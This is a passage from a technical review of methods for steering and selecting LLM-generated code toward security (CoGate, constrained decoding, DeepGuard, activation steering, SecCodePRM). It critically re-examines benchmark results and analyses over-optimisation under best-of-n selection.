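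To test the diagnosis, Hu and colleagues stopped StarCoder-7B at fixed prefixes and compared continuing from the expert's token with continuing from the generator's own, using 25 continuations for each. At a threshold of 0.1, the expert's interventions lowered the chance that a program was both working and secure. At thresholds between about 0.5 and 0.7 they raised it, and above 0.9 the expert hardly intervened. This experiment isolates the effect of a single token, which a comparison of complete systems cannot do.

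The main results come from CWEval, a benchmark in five programming languages that tests function and security together. According to Hu and colleagues, the expert had not been trained on its vulnerability types. The table gives func-sec@1 and func-sec@10 in percent, with the entropy gate for CoGate:

| Generator | @1, alone | @1, CoSec+ | @1, CoGate | @10, alone | @10, CoSec+ | @10, CoGate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
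| CodeGen-2.7B | 7.9 | 9.8 | 10.9 | 27.5 | 30.8 | 33.1 |
| CodeGen-6.1B | 10.5 | 11.2 | 12.6 | 34.6 | 36.8 | 44.4 |
| StarCoder-1B | 8.1 | 10.0 | 11.1 | 27.9 | 31.0 | 33.3 |
| StarCoder-7B | 10.9 | 12.7 | 13.1 | 29.6 | 32.8 | 35.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 9.2 | 11.0 | 12.4 | 30.2 | 33.4 | 36.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 13.6 | 16.4 | 19.8 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 56.8 |

CoGate outperforms CoSec+ on every generator. The headline gain of 12.6 points is for Qwen with ten attempts, where one good program among the ten counts as a success. With a single attempt, the gain is 3.4 points for Qwen and between 0.4 and 1.4 for the others. Hu and colleagues also chose the threshold for each model family by maximising func-sec@10 on a separate part of CWEval. This favours CoGate, because the CoSec+ rule uses a fixed setting. All six generators are old and weak by the standards of 2026, and it is unclear how much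 a small expert could improve a current one.

The effect of temperature fits the diagnosis well. A higher *temperature* makes both models' choices more random, which flattens the expert's distribution. With ten attempts, CoGate's average lead over CoSec+ grew from 1.7 points at a temperature of 0.4 to 8.4 points at 1.0.

Results on familiar vulnerability types are more mixed. CoSec+ lowered the security ratio of three of the six generators, which supports the claim that ungated guidance can do harm. CoGate's entropy gate achieved a higher security ratio than CoSec+ on five generators, but on StarCoder-1B it scored 37.7%, below both CoSec+ (56.4%) and the unguided generator (40.9%). The simpler gate, based on the highest probability, beat CoSec+ on all six. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks without a security element, StarCoder-7B's pass rate fell from 19.5% to 15.2% with the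 entropy gate.

### Hand-written constraints

A rule can replace the learned score if someone knows in advance what safe code should contain. Fu and colleagues wrote such rules as keywords and templates, an approach called *constrained decoding*. For the unsubscribe handler, a constraint might require a placeholder in the query and forbid a quotation mark followed by string joining. Their decoder, *constrained beam sampling*, keeps several partial programs at once and looks for continuations that satisfy the constraints. In the guided distribution, a forbidden token has a value of minus infinity, so its probability is zero regardless of the probability the generator gives it.

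With CodeGen-2.7B, the constraints raised the share of programs that were both working and secure from 33.77% to 51.25%, much more than the three-point gain from the trained security component that Fu and colleagues re-examined on a generator of the same size. With Llama3-8B, however, the share of working programs fell from 82.20% to 72.21%. Both comparisons are with unconstrained beam sampling, and the decoder could try up to 100 outputs per prompt.

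The loss probably occurs because a constraint checks the text without accounting for what the generator will do next. If the decoder forces a question mark into the query, a generator that would otherwise have joined strings may never pass the address to `db.execute`, and the handler will then fail. A value that covered both security and function would be low for that question mark, because it reflects how the generator usually continues.

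In *DEEPGUARD*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) later tested the constraint method, under the name CodeGuard+, on five other generators. The share of programs that both worked and were secure rose on all five, by 1.6 to 19.5 points. The share that worked, secure or not, fell on three, by as much as 7.8 points on Seed-Coder-8B. Both the gains and the losses seem to be real, and they vary widely between generators.

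*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) explains how a decoder can enforce a formal property, such as correct use of types. After each sampled token, a partial parser and a type checker determine whether the code so far can still be completed as a well-typed program. If it can't, the decoder rejects the token and samples again. No comparable checker covers every kind of security flaw, so someone has to write constraints for each weakness, and specifying the safe pattern in full already solves much of the problem.

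### Steering without a second model

DeepGuard, the method that Huang and colleagues propose, changes the generator's weights first. It then adds a fixed security bias to the generator's *logits*, the raw scores that become token probabilities. During training, the system gives each token a number $T$ between −1 and 1, raising it when the token appears in secure code and lowering it when the token appears in vulnerable code. When a request arrives, a small scoring component rates the prompt's security as $\bar{s}$, between 0 and 1. The bias for each token is then

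$$b(z) = (1 - \bar{s})\,\frac{T(z)}{\max |T|}$$

Adding $b$ to a logit multiplies the token's probability by $e^b$ before rescaling, so $b$ takes the place of $V/\beta$ in the guided distribution. But $b$ depends only on the token and the prompt, so a bias that favours the question mark favours it in every string and comment as well as in the query.

Huang and colleagues compared their method with the alternatives on a benchmark that tests function and security. The figures are the percentages of programs that passed both:

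| Generator | Unmodified | CoSec | CodeGuard+ | DeepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 69.6 | 63.1 | 71.2 | 80.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.9 | 64.1 | 70.3 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 57.0 | 59.2 | 76.5 | 68.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 68.8 | 62.2 | 75.8 | 70.4 |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 61.8 | 62.8 | 63.8 | 80.7 |

CoSec's average is slightly below that of the unmodified generators. Its original evaluation, which used security ratio, suggested a much stronger result. CodeGuard+ beats DeepGuard on both DeepSeek models.

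Removing the crude bias cut DeepGuard's score on Seed-Coder-8B from 80.7% to 61.5%, about the same as the unmodified generator's, so changing the weights achieved almost nothing there by itself. Most of the security tests cover weakness types that also appear in DeepGuard's training data, where certain tokens are good clues to whether code is safe. On ordinary code the bias is mainly a hindrance, and it lowered Seed-Coder's pass rate on HumanEval from 79.6% to 72.1%.

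*Activation steering* changes a language model's *activations*, the long lists of numbers that represent the text so far and from which the model calculates next-token probabilities. Adding the right vector to these numbers can make some kinds of continuation more likely. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (Yu, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) introduces MoC, short for "mixture of corrections", which trains a simple classifier for each vulnerability type to recognise vulnerable code from the activations. When a classifier flags a vulnerability during generation, the system adds a correction that points towards secure code.

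One version of MoC raised the security rate of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B from 76.8% to 84.3%, and its HumanEval pass rate from 79.9% to 82.0%. On the 3B and 14B models, no version raised the security rate by more than about one point. MoC's corrections weaken as the program gets longer. Without this decay, the 7B model's security rate was slightly higher, at 85.8%, but its pass rate dropped to 69.6%. The two rates come from different sets of tasks, so they don't show how many programs were both secure and working.

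The components of a code generator that best reveal a vulnerability may be the wrong ones to adjust to correct it. In *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, Yan and Yao (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B's *attention heads*, the components that move information between positions in the text. They ranked the heads once by how well a classifier could recognise vulnerable code from each head's output, and again by how much switching each head off changed the model's preference for safe code. The two rankings were almost unrelated.

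Their method, DuoSteer, steers the heads that influence the output by adding one vector for security and another for correctness. They calculate the security vector from pairs of safe and vulnerable programs, and the correctness vector from pairs of safe programs of which only one works. On 51 tasks prone to unsafe deserialisation, where a program turns untrusted data into objects that may run code, the share of vulnerable programs fell from 64.7% to zero, and the share that GPT-4.1 judged correct rose from 58.8% to 94.1%. This was the best result among the five vulnerability types, and Yan and Yao chose the settings using the same tasks they tested on. For path traversal, where an attacker reaches files outside the intended folder, the share of vulnerable programs fell only from 32.9% to 30.0%, while the share judged correct fell from 72.9% to 61.4%. With settings chosen on separate data,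 DuoSteer still beat the unmodified model on four of the five types.

### Access, delay and early mistakes

| Method | Access to the generator | Second model must share its vocabulary | Extra work per token | Can it undo a token? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | next-token probabilities | yes | up to 200 candidate scores | no |
| CoSec, CoGate | next-token probabilities | yes | one pass of a small model | no |
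| CodeGuard+ | next-token probabilities | no second model | several partial programs at once | only by dropping a partial program |
| DeepGuard | weights and activations | no second model | one addition to the logits | no |
| MoC | activations | no second model | one classifier per vulnerability type | no |
| DuoSteer | activations | no second model | vector additions at selected heads | no |

All these methods need more access than a customer of a commercial model usually has, whereas best-of-n and step-level search can work with the text alone. Those two also let the reward model split the text into its own tokens. FUDGE and co-decoding have to match probabilities token by token, so Hu and colleagues took each expert from the same family as its generator. Their experts mostly have 6% to 19% as many parameters as the generator, which should increase the computation per token by roughly the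 same share.

Reconsidering security too often can make generation very slow. DeepGuard normally calculates its bias once, from the prompt, and takes 6.9 seconds to generate 300 tokens. When Huang and colleagues updated the bias every 64 tokens, generation took 39% longer. With an update at every token, it took 239 seconds, about 35 times as long as normal. Infrequent updates are practical, but up to 64 tokens may pass before the system reacts, which is about the length of a whole block in SecCodePRM's data.

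Errors in the score do more harm because guidance cannot undo a token. Once the quotation mark is in the query, guidance can only make a later repair more likely, such as a check that rejects dangerous addresses. The rollback method of Lunghi and colleagues can delete the whole line. Yang and Klein suggest combining guidance with choosing among several finished texts, so the system could at least discard a program that went wrong early. *Autoregressive, Yet Revisable*, presented at ICML 2026, proposes letting the generator revise earlier code as it writes, which would avoid the delay of calling an external tool.

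## Whether the chosen programs are safer and still work

Token-level guidance changes what the generator writes, so a wrong score can break a program that would otherwise have worked. A reward model that only chooses among finished programs avoids this risk, though it can still choose the wrong one. Yu and colleagues tested SecCodePRM in this selecting role, and their results are the most direct evidence on whether a learned security score leads to safer code that still works.

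They used three benchmarks: SVEN (ten candidates per task), CWEval (twenty) and LiveCodeBench (programming-contest problems with no security element). They compared SecCodePRM's choices with those of QwenPRM, the general-purpose reward model from the PrimeVul comparison, and on CWEval and LiveCodeBench also with a baseline labelled "Probability".

The description of the experiments lists the generators as Qwen2.5-Coder with 7 and 32 billion parameters, but the CWEval results list the larger one as Qwen3-Coder with 30 billion. The larger generator therefore probably differs between CWEval and LiveCodeBench.

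### Results on SVEN

The program SecCodePRM ranked first was secure 85% of the time under most aggregation rules, compared with about 75% for a random choice. According to the main text, SecCodePRM and QwenPRM scored about the same at SR@3 and QwenPRM was slightly ahead at SR@5, but the appendix shows SecCodePRM ahead at every k.

These results are weak evidence because they probably cover only 13 tasks and include no check that the code works. Security was measured with CodeQL, which Yu and colleagues also name as a source of training labels, so the reward model may have learned to miss some of the same weaknesses that CodeQL misses. Static analysers can miss many. Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026), in *SPLASH*, tested several and found that they reported the relevant weakness in only 15% of programs that worked but failed a security test. The analysers also reported a weakness in 12% of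 secure programs.

### Results on CWEval

CWEval is a better test because it runs the code. Its 119 tasks cover 31 weakness types in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. Santos de Moura and colleagues explain that each task has a functional test suite and a security test that feeds the program an input designed to trigger one weakness. A program fails the security test only if it behaves insecurely on that input.

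| Generator | Selection | func@1 | func-sec@1 | func-sec@3 | func-sec@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | "Probability" | 56.81 | 32.65 | 40.21 | 42.97 |
| 7B | QwenPRM | 57.14 | 38.66 | 46.22 | 51.26 |
| 7B | SecCodePRM | 59.66 | 42.86 | 47.06 | 49.58 |
| 30B | "Probability" | 67.06 | 41.64 | 45.46 | 46.90 |
| 30B | QwenPRM | 73.11 | 47.90 | 56.30 | 56.30 |
| 30B | SecCodePRM | 78.15 | 54.62 | 57.98 | 57.98 |

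With one program per task, SecCodePRM raised the share of programs that both worked and were secure by 10.2 percentage points over "Probability" on the smaller generator and by 13.0 points on the larger one. It also raised the share of working programs, by 2.9 and 11.1 points respectively.

The baseline labeled "Probability" is almost certainly an average over all twenty candidates, which is what random selection achieves and what a developer who asks for one program can expect. The label suggests a method that takes the candidate the generator itself rates most probable, but a method that chooses one program for each of the 119 tasks has to succeed on a whole number of tasks, as QwenPRM does with 46 (38.66%). The baseline's 32.65% would be 38.85 tasks. It does match 777 of the 2,380 programs in all the pools together, and the baseline's other three results for a single program also match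 whole numbers of programs. The chance that all four would match by accident is below 1%.

A true probability ranking might have been a stronger or a weaker baseline. Ramesh and Huang (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection*, tested one on CWEval's 25 Python tasks, with eight candidates from each of four generators. For three of the four, the candidate with the highest average probability per token scored worse on function and security combined than the first sample did. Rahman and colleagues found that ranking helped on a much larger set of tasks, where choosing the program with the highest generator confidence gave secure code 65% of the time, compared with 54% for a random choice.

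### Whether all the methods chose from the same candidates

Because the baseline is an average over random choices, it sets a limit on what any selector could have found in the same pools. Take the larger generator. Three random programs include at least one that works and is secure on 45.46% of tasks, and five do on 46.90%, so the fourth and fifth programs add an average of 0.72 points each. An additional random program helps only if all the earlier ones failed, so each adds no more than the one before. The remaining fifteen can therefore add at most

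$$15 \times 0.72 = 10.8 \text{ points}$$

which brings the total to 57.7%, or 68 whole tasks. No selector could find a working and secure program on more tasks than that. With its top three choices, SecCodePRM found one on 69.

Rounding in the published figures cannot explain the extra task. Even getting close to the limit would require an unusual set of pools, in which about 17 tasks had exactly one good program among twenty and SecCodePRM ranked nearly all of those programs in its top three. More likely, the reward models chose from a better set of candidates than the one used for the baseline, perhaps from another sampling run. In that case, some of the 13-point gain on the larger generator did not come from selection.

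The results for the 7B generator pass the same check, and there the gain over random selection is too large to put down to luck. Let $p_i$ be the share of good programs among the candidates for task $i$. The number of tasks on which a random selector succeeds then has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)} \;\le\; \sqrt{119 \times 0.3265 \times 0.6735} \approx 5.1$$

SecCodePRM succeeded on 51 tasks, about 12 more than the random average, so it was at least 2.4 standard deviations ahead.

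### Better security or better code in general

A selector that doesn't assess security can still raise func-sec@1 by choosing more programs that work. Dividing func-sec@1 by func@1 gives the share of working programs that are also secure, which separates gains in security from gains in functionality. The table shows this share and the number of tasks, out of 119, in each category. The figures for random selection are averages.

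| Generator | Selection | Works, secure | Works, vulnerable | Does not work | Secure share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Random | 38.85 | 28.75 | 51.4 | 57.5% |
| 7B | QwenPRM | 46 | 22 | 51 | 67.6% |
| 7B | SecCodePRM | 51 | 20 | 48 | 71.8% |
| 30B | Random | 49.55 | 30.25 | 39.2 | 62.1% |
| 30B | QwenPRM | 57 | 30 | 32 | 65.5% |
| 30B | SecCodePRM | 65 | 28 | 26 | 69.9% |

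On the smaller generator, most of the improvement is in security. If SecCodePRM's working programs had been secure only as often as those chosen at random, its func-sec@1 would have been 34.3%. Choosing more working programs therefore accounts for 1.6 points of the 10.2-point gain, and choosing safer ones for the other 8.6.

On the larger generator, the same calculation attributes 6.9 points to function and 6.1 to security. The number of working but vulnerable programs fell only slightly, from about 30 to 28. These are the dangerous ones in practice, because a developer who runs only functional tests will accept them. SecCodePRM mainly selected fewer broken programs.

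QwenPRM had no security training, yet it achieved 6.0 of the 10.2 points on the smaller generator and 6.3 of the 13.0 on the larger one. It had classified most PrimeVul functions as vulnerable, fixed or not, but a model that scores everything too low can still rank programs well, because selection uses only the order of the scores. QwenPRM is a reasonable stand-in for a judge of general quality, given how well general reward models carry over to code in Chen and colleagues' results. The working programs SecCodePRM chose were secure about four percentage points more often than QwenPRM's on both generators. That difference is a better estimate of what the security training added than the gain over random selection.

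The division has a weakness, because the methods produced working programs on different tasks. If the extra tasks on which SecCodePRM chose a working program were easy to solve securely, its secure share would rise even if it judged security no better. Wu and colleagues allow for this in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* by also comparing models on the 271 tasks where all six produced working code. Yu and colleagues publish no results for individual tasks, so nobody else can make the same comparison for SecCodePRM.

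### How certain the lead over QwenPRM is

SecCodePRM's lead in func-sec@1 is five tasks on the smaller generator and eight on the larger one. How easily chance could produce such leads depends on the number of tasks on which exactly one of the two reward models succeeded. If the models were equally good, each would have an even chance of winning any such task. If there were only five such tasks on the smaller generator and SecCodePRM won them all, chance would produce a result that one-sided, in either direction, 6% of the time. If SecCodePRM won 15 and lost 10, chance would produce a lead of at least five tasks, in either direction, 42% of the time.

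The eight-task lead is stronger evidence. The probability of a lead this large arising by chance is below 1% with eight wins and no losses, and 4% with ten wins and two losses. With three or more losses, it exceeds the usual 5% limit. SecCodePRM led on both generators, which makes luck less likely, but both leads come from the same 119 tasks, so they are not independent.

### Where SecCodePRM falls behind

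On the smaller generator, QwenPRM did better than SecCodePRM when each model's top five programs per task counted instead of only the top one. QwenPRM's top five included a working and secure program on 61 tasks, compared with 59 for SecCodePRM. They included a working program, secure or not, on 84 tasks, compared with 82. Yu and colleagues nevertheless write in their appendix that SecCodePRM consistently had the best results on both measures.

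Falling behind with five choices matters less than falling behind with one, because success with five means only that at least one of the programs is good, and someone still has to identify it. The measure also favours variety, so a selector gains little from its last four choices if they are near-copies of the first.

LiveCodeBench tests whether choosing for security harms ordinary programming. All but one of the published percentages match whole numbers of problems out of 511, including those for "Probability", which may therefore be a real ranking here. With one program per problem, the numbers solved were:

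| Generator | "Probability" | QwenPRM | SecCodePRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 207 (40.51%) | 222 (43.44%) | 212 (41.49%) |
| 32B | 272 (53.23%) | 272 (53.23%) | 282 (55.19%) |

SecCodePRM solved ten fewer problems than QwenPRM on the smaller generator and ten more on the larger one, so each solved 494 in total. "Probability" did better than both on the larger generator with five programs per problem.

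### The claim that safety costs nothing

In their lay summary for ICML, Yu and colleagues write that SecCodePRM improves safety "without making the code any less functional". In the full paper, they call security and functionality "synergistic", meaning that selecting programs for one also improves the other. The case for this is based on how selection works, what secure code is like and the benchmark results.

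Selection has an advantage over training and token-level guidance because every candidate comes from the unchanged generator, so if the generator writes working programs, the selector can choose from them. But the candidates' average quality predicts the quality of the chosen program only when the choice is random. Suppose 19 of 20 unsubscribe handlers work and one only reads the address. Random selection returns the useless one 5% of the time, while selecting by a score that ranks it safest returns it every time. Kadam found this kind of loss with two Gemma generators, where best-of-n passed fewer hidden tests as the number of samples grew. The best reason to think SecCodePRM avoids this problem is that it learned what secure code looks like from real functions in working projects, so its training did little to favor empty ones. Its func@1 was also higher than the baseline's on both generators.

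Yu and colleagues attribute the improvement in functional correctness to their training data, arguing that safe code is also high-quality code. This is plausible for some flaws, such as a missing length check in C, which can crash a program as well as expose it to attack. A reward model that gives such code low scores will also reject some broken programs. The explanation is less plausible for the unsubscribe handler, because its safe and vulnerable versions both pass the functional test.

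The results on the smaller generator also fit this explanation poorly, because the secure share of working programs rose by 14 points while func@1 rose by only 3. Kadam cites a study by the code-quality company Sonar that found "no direct correlation" between a model's pass rate and the number of issues in its passing solutions, though the study compared different models rather than candidates from one model. Pushing for security can also break code. Of the inference-time methods in *SoK*, repeated self-criticism produced the highest secure share among working programs, but often by breaking programs that had worked before. The share of programs that both worked and were secure did not change significantly.

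The strongest support for a link between security and function is the 11-point rise in func@1 on the larger generator, but the baseline there may have had worse candidates. The comparison with QwenPRM avoids that problem, and SecCodePRM's choices worked on six more tasks than QwenPRM's. The security labels may not be the reason, since SecCodePRM started as a code generator and may have kept some of its ability to recognise good code. Training the same model on labels unrelated to security and letting it choose from the same candidates would show how much the security labels contribute.

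The no-trade-off claim also depends on the benchmarks being able to detect a loss of functionality. CWEval can detect a large one. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), CodeGuarder made a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's code more secure but broke so much of it that a smaller share was both secure and functional than with a plain prompt. A small loss is harder to detect with 119 tasks. On the smaller generator, SecCodePRM's choices worked on 71 tasks and random choices on an average of 67.6. The random result has a standard deviation of up to 5.4 tasks, so these figures are compatible with a true loss of several percentage points.

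LiveCodeBench has more problems, and SecCodePRM did slightly better than the baseline there on both generators, so a large loss is unlikely. But contest problems are a narrow sample of programming. Neither benchmark measures how easy the chosen programs are to maintain, and an overcautious program that rejects unusual but legitimate input fails only if a test includes such input. Problems that a generator saw in training also test the selector less well, because most of the candidates may be correct. *SecPI* (2026), which trains generators to reason about security, uses only LiveCodeBench problems published after its models' training data ends. Yu and colleagues mention no such filter.

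The experiments therefore support only the claim that choosing with SecCodePRM caused no visible loss of function on short programs. They do not establish that security and function improve together. Choosing for security might also yield fewer working programs than choosing for correctness from the same candidates, and a comparison with random selection would miss that loss. QwenPRM led by ten problems on the 7B generator, which suggests such a loss, but trailed by ten on the 32B generator.

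### Other studies that choose code by a security score

No independent team appears to have repeated SecCodePRM's generation experiments, and Wu and colleagues used SecCoderX's reward model only for training.

SPLASH, the system that Rahman and colleagues built, is the closest parallel. It chooses among finished programs with a score from a language model, but without training that model for security. The system first removes the comments from a program, so that a remark such as "prevent path traversal" cannot influence the result. It then gives the code to an *auditor* model twice, once with instructions to review it for security and once for readability and style. In both cases the auditor should return the code unchanged if nothing needs fixing. The auditor doesn't actually write anything. The system only reads off how probable each token $c_t$ of the existing program would be as the next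 token of the auditor's reply, and calculates

$$d_t = \log P_{\text{style}}(c_t) - \log P_{\text{security}}(c_t)$$

A high $d_t$ means that the security reviewer gives a much lower probability to copying the token than the style reviewer does. In one program, the generator passed a user's expression straight to `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code. The style reviewer gave the token after `eval` a probability of 51%. The security reviewer gave it less than 1% because it predicted a safer way of reading the expression, so $d_t$ was at least 3.9. SPLASH combines these values into a score for each candidate program and chooses the program with the lowest score.

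Subtracting the style score removes penalties unrelated to security, such as one for an unusual variable name. The method can also respond to a missing check, because the security reviewer assigns a high probability to the check at that point and a low probability to copying the code that is there instead.

Rahman and colleagues tested this on 63,684 programs that 12 generators wrote for 899 tasks, including tasks from CWEval. SPLASH chose secure code in 74% of the pools where the choice could make a difference, compared with 54% for random selection. They also asked a leading language model to judge a sample of the programs directly. On that sample, SPLASH was right 77% of the time and the language model 68%. There is now much more evidence for SPLASH than for SecCodePRM that a model's security score can identify the safer of several finished programs. SecCodePRM's specialised training may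 not be necessary for this, but nobody has compared the two methods on the same candidates.

The 74% applies only to pools that contained both secure and insecure working programs, and many pools did not. Among working but insecure programs, 86% came from pools in which every other working program was also insecure. The task explained 57% of the variation in whether a working program was insecure, while the choice of generator explained only 6%. SecCodePRM's CWEval baseline has a similar pattern. With the larger generator, drawing five random programs instead of one raised the chance of getting a working and secure program only from 41.6% to 46.9%, because most tasks had either many good candidates or hardly any.

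Ramesh and Huang combined several kinds of evidence in one selector. It discarded programs that didn't parse, import or run on a sample input, then ranked the rest by test results, static analysis and judgments from three language models. On the 25 Python tasks from CWEval, the combined score for function and security rose by 1 to 12 points over the first sample. The gain was smallest for the generator whose first sample scored best. When they fitted the weights to data, the test results received nearly all the weight, and the language-model judgments received almost none or a negative weight.

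That finding doesn't apply directly to a reward model like SecCodePRM, because the selector had access to results from the benchmark's own tests, and developers rarely have security tests for newly generated code. The finding does suggest that a learned score is most useful where such tests are missing, and that a system with trustworthy tests should run them first.

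## What happens when selection pressure grows

SecCodePRM chose among ten or twenty programs per task. A larger pool is more likely to contain a safe, working program, but also an unsafe or broken one that the reward model scores too highly.

### The ceiling for a pass/fail score

Suppose the reward model only passes or rejects programs, as SecCodePRM does under the threshold rule. For one task, let $s$ be the share of the generator's programs that are secure. The model passes a secure program with probability $a$ and a vulnerable one with probability $b$. A share $sa$ of all samples is then secure and passes, and a share $(1-s)b$ is vulnerable and passes, so

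$$P(\text{secure} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{sa}{sa + (1-s)b}$$

The result doesn't depend on the number of samples $n$, because all passing programs get the same score. With $s = 0.5$, $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.4$, the result is 0.45/0.65, or 69%.

A larger $n$ does raise the chance that at least one program passes. If the system returns a passing program when it has one and otherwise returns nothing, the outcomes per request are:

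| Samples | Secure program | Vulnerable program | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 20% | 35% |
| 2 | 61% | 27% | 12% |
| 4 | 68% | 30% | 2% |
| 16 | 69% | 31% | 0% |

The first four samples provide almost all the benefit, but the developer also receives more vulnerable programs than before. If the system must always return a program, and so returns a rejected one when none passes, its security rate is 50% with one sample and rises towards the same 69% with more samples.

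Raising the ceiling requires a better generator or reward model. Halving $b$ to 0.2 would raise it to 82%, while increasing $a$ to 1 would raise it only to 71%. Missed flaws do more damage than false alarms because further samples can replace a safe program that the reward model wrongly rejected.

If a generator writes secure code half the time, SecCodePRM's error rates on PreciseBugs imply that selection can raise that rate to at most 72% or 55%, depending on which of the two reported shares of vulnerable test programs is correct.

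### Why accepted programs can get worse with more samples

The ceiling is fixed for each task, but the share of accepted programs that are secure across many tasks can fall as $n$ grows. For example, if 90% of programs are secure on an easy task and 5% on a hard one, with $a$ and $b$ as before, then 95% of passing programs are secure on the easy task and 11% on the hard one. With one sample per task, the easy task supplies two thirds of the accepted programs, and 67% of all accepted programs are secure. With many samples, both tasks almost always produce an accepted program, so each supplies about half of the total and the secure share drops to 53%.

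Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed this with unit tests in place of a reward model. They generated 200 programs per task, accepted those that passed the original HumanEval tests, and checked the accepted programs against the much larger HumanEval+ test suite. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, steeply for Llama-3.1-70B and more gradually for the Code Llama models. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematics, where human experts found more wrong answers among those accepted for questions that had needed more attempts.

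Passing programs from weaker generators were also wrong more often. For several of these generators, even unlimited resampling could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, because their passing programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts.

Stroebl and colleagues then assigned a penalty to each wrong program that the tests let through. When the penalty was four times the benefit of a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even with no penalty for computation. At a high enough penalty, the best number was zero. In the 69% example, the break-even penalty is 2.25 times the benefit, which is the ratio of secure to vulnerable programs among those that pass. They studied ordinary bugs, but they name security as a field where the penalty may be especially high.

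### How far best-of-n moves from the generator

With graded scores, a larger $n$ also makes the selection stricter. Best-of-n works roughly like a pass mark that only the top $1/n$ of the generator's programs clear, so the mark rises as $n$ grows. The formula above still applies if $a$ and $b$ are the shares of secure and vulnerable programs that score above that mark. Security can therefore keep improving well beyond the fourth sample if the highest-scoring programs are secure.

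The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which token-level guidance uses as its penalty, measures how far this selection moves the output from the generator's own distribution. Let $u$ be the share of the generator's programs that score lower than a given program. For one random sample, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The highest of $n$ samples lies below $u$ with probability $u^n$, so its density is $nu^{n-1}$. The divergence is

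$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \ln n + (n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln u\,du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

because the second integral equals $-1/n$. The calculation assumes that no two programs tie. Ties and duplicates make the divergence smaller, so the formula is an upper bound.

The bound grows slowly, from 0.64 at $n = 4$ to 1.84 at $n = 16$ and 3.62 at $n = 100$, so best-of-n is a fairly gentle form of optimisation. But the density reaches $n$ at the top of the ranking, so a rare program that the reward model scores highest can become almost $n$ times as likely as before.

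Suppose that 50% of the generator's unsubscribe handlers are secure and work, 49% are vulnerable, and 1% do nothing. The reward model always ranks a secure handler above a vulnerable one. Its only error is to put the handlers that do nothing first. Best-of-n returns:

| Samples | Secure and works | Vulnerable | Does nothing | Bound on divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 49.0% | 1.0% | 0 |
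| 4 | 90.3% | 5.8% | 3.9% | 0.64 |
| 6 | 92.8% | 1.4% | 5.9% | 0.96 |
| 16 | 85.1% | 0.0% | 14.9% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 52.6% | 0.0% | 47.4% | 3.17 |

The share of good programs peaks at six samples. By 64 samples it has fallen almost to its starting level, although the security rate has risen to 100%. Selecting the highest-scoring program favors programs with a handler that does nothing. A test on randomly chosen pairs of programs would hardly reveal this problem, because few pairs would include such a handler.

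This is called *over-optimisation*, which means selecting so hard on an imperfect score that true quality stops rising or starts to fall. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which Stroebl and colleagues cite for the finding that optimising against a stand-in reward model can lower true performance. If the reward model's errors were small and unrelated to how unusual a program is, the share of good programs would level off or keep rising instead of declining.

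### What happened to generated code

Kadam measured best-of-n with 1, 4, 8 and 16 model calls per task, where each call produces one program. The selector was a static-analysis ranker, not a learned reward model. It discarded programs that failed the public examples in the prompt, then chose the one with the fewest weighted findings from the analysers Pylint, Bandit and Safety. The figures are the percentages of tasks on which the chosen program passed the benchmark's hidden tests:

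| Benchmark and generator | 1 call | 4 calls | 8 calls | 16 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.40 | 98.11 | 95.75 | 97.74 |
| HumanEval+, gpt-oss-120b | 81.27 | 84.85 | 84.97 | 86.97 |
| HumanEval+, Gemma 4 31B | 96.06 | 94.01 | 95.52 | 90.88 |
| HumanEval+, Gemma 4 26B | 89.16 | 86.38 | 85.68 | 85.46 |
| CWEval func-sec@1, Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.85 | 78.17 | 74.43 | 86.29 |
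| CWEval func-sec@1, gpt-oss-120b | 45.02 | 48.10 | 48.03 | 51.46 |
| CWEval func-sec@1, Gemma 4 31B | 49.48 | 55.42 | 51.80 | 46.68 |
| CWEval func-sec@1, Gemma 4 26B | 47.28 | 50.38 | 53.88 | 50.36 |

Both Gemma models passed fewer hidden tests on HumanEval+ with 16 calls than with one. The 31B model lost 5.2 points, more than the 95% margin of about 3.0. The 26B model lost 3.7 points, slightly less than its margin of 4.0. The analysers' maintainability findings kept falling, from 26.5 to 13.4 per thousand lines for the 31B model. This combination of improving scores and declining hidden-test results looks like over-optimisation. Kadam suggests that a larger pool more often contains a minimal program that passes the public examples and fails the hidden tests, but adds that the data are insufficient to settle this.

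Some of the loss probably comes from a change in temperature. The open generators ran at a temperature of 0.2 for the single call and 0.8 for best-of-n, so going from one call to four changed the sampling as well as the selection. In a control with four calls, best-of-n scored 0.4 to 1.7 points higher on HumanEval+ at 0.2 than at 0.8. Between four and 16 calls the temperature stayed at 0.8, and the 31B model lost 3.1 points, about the margin of error, while the 26B model lost only 0.9. HumanEval+ is also an old benchmark, and the 31B model had little room to improve on it because it started at 96%. On contest problems from after that model's training, best-of-n with four calls did slightly better than one call, but the budget curves don't cover those problems.

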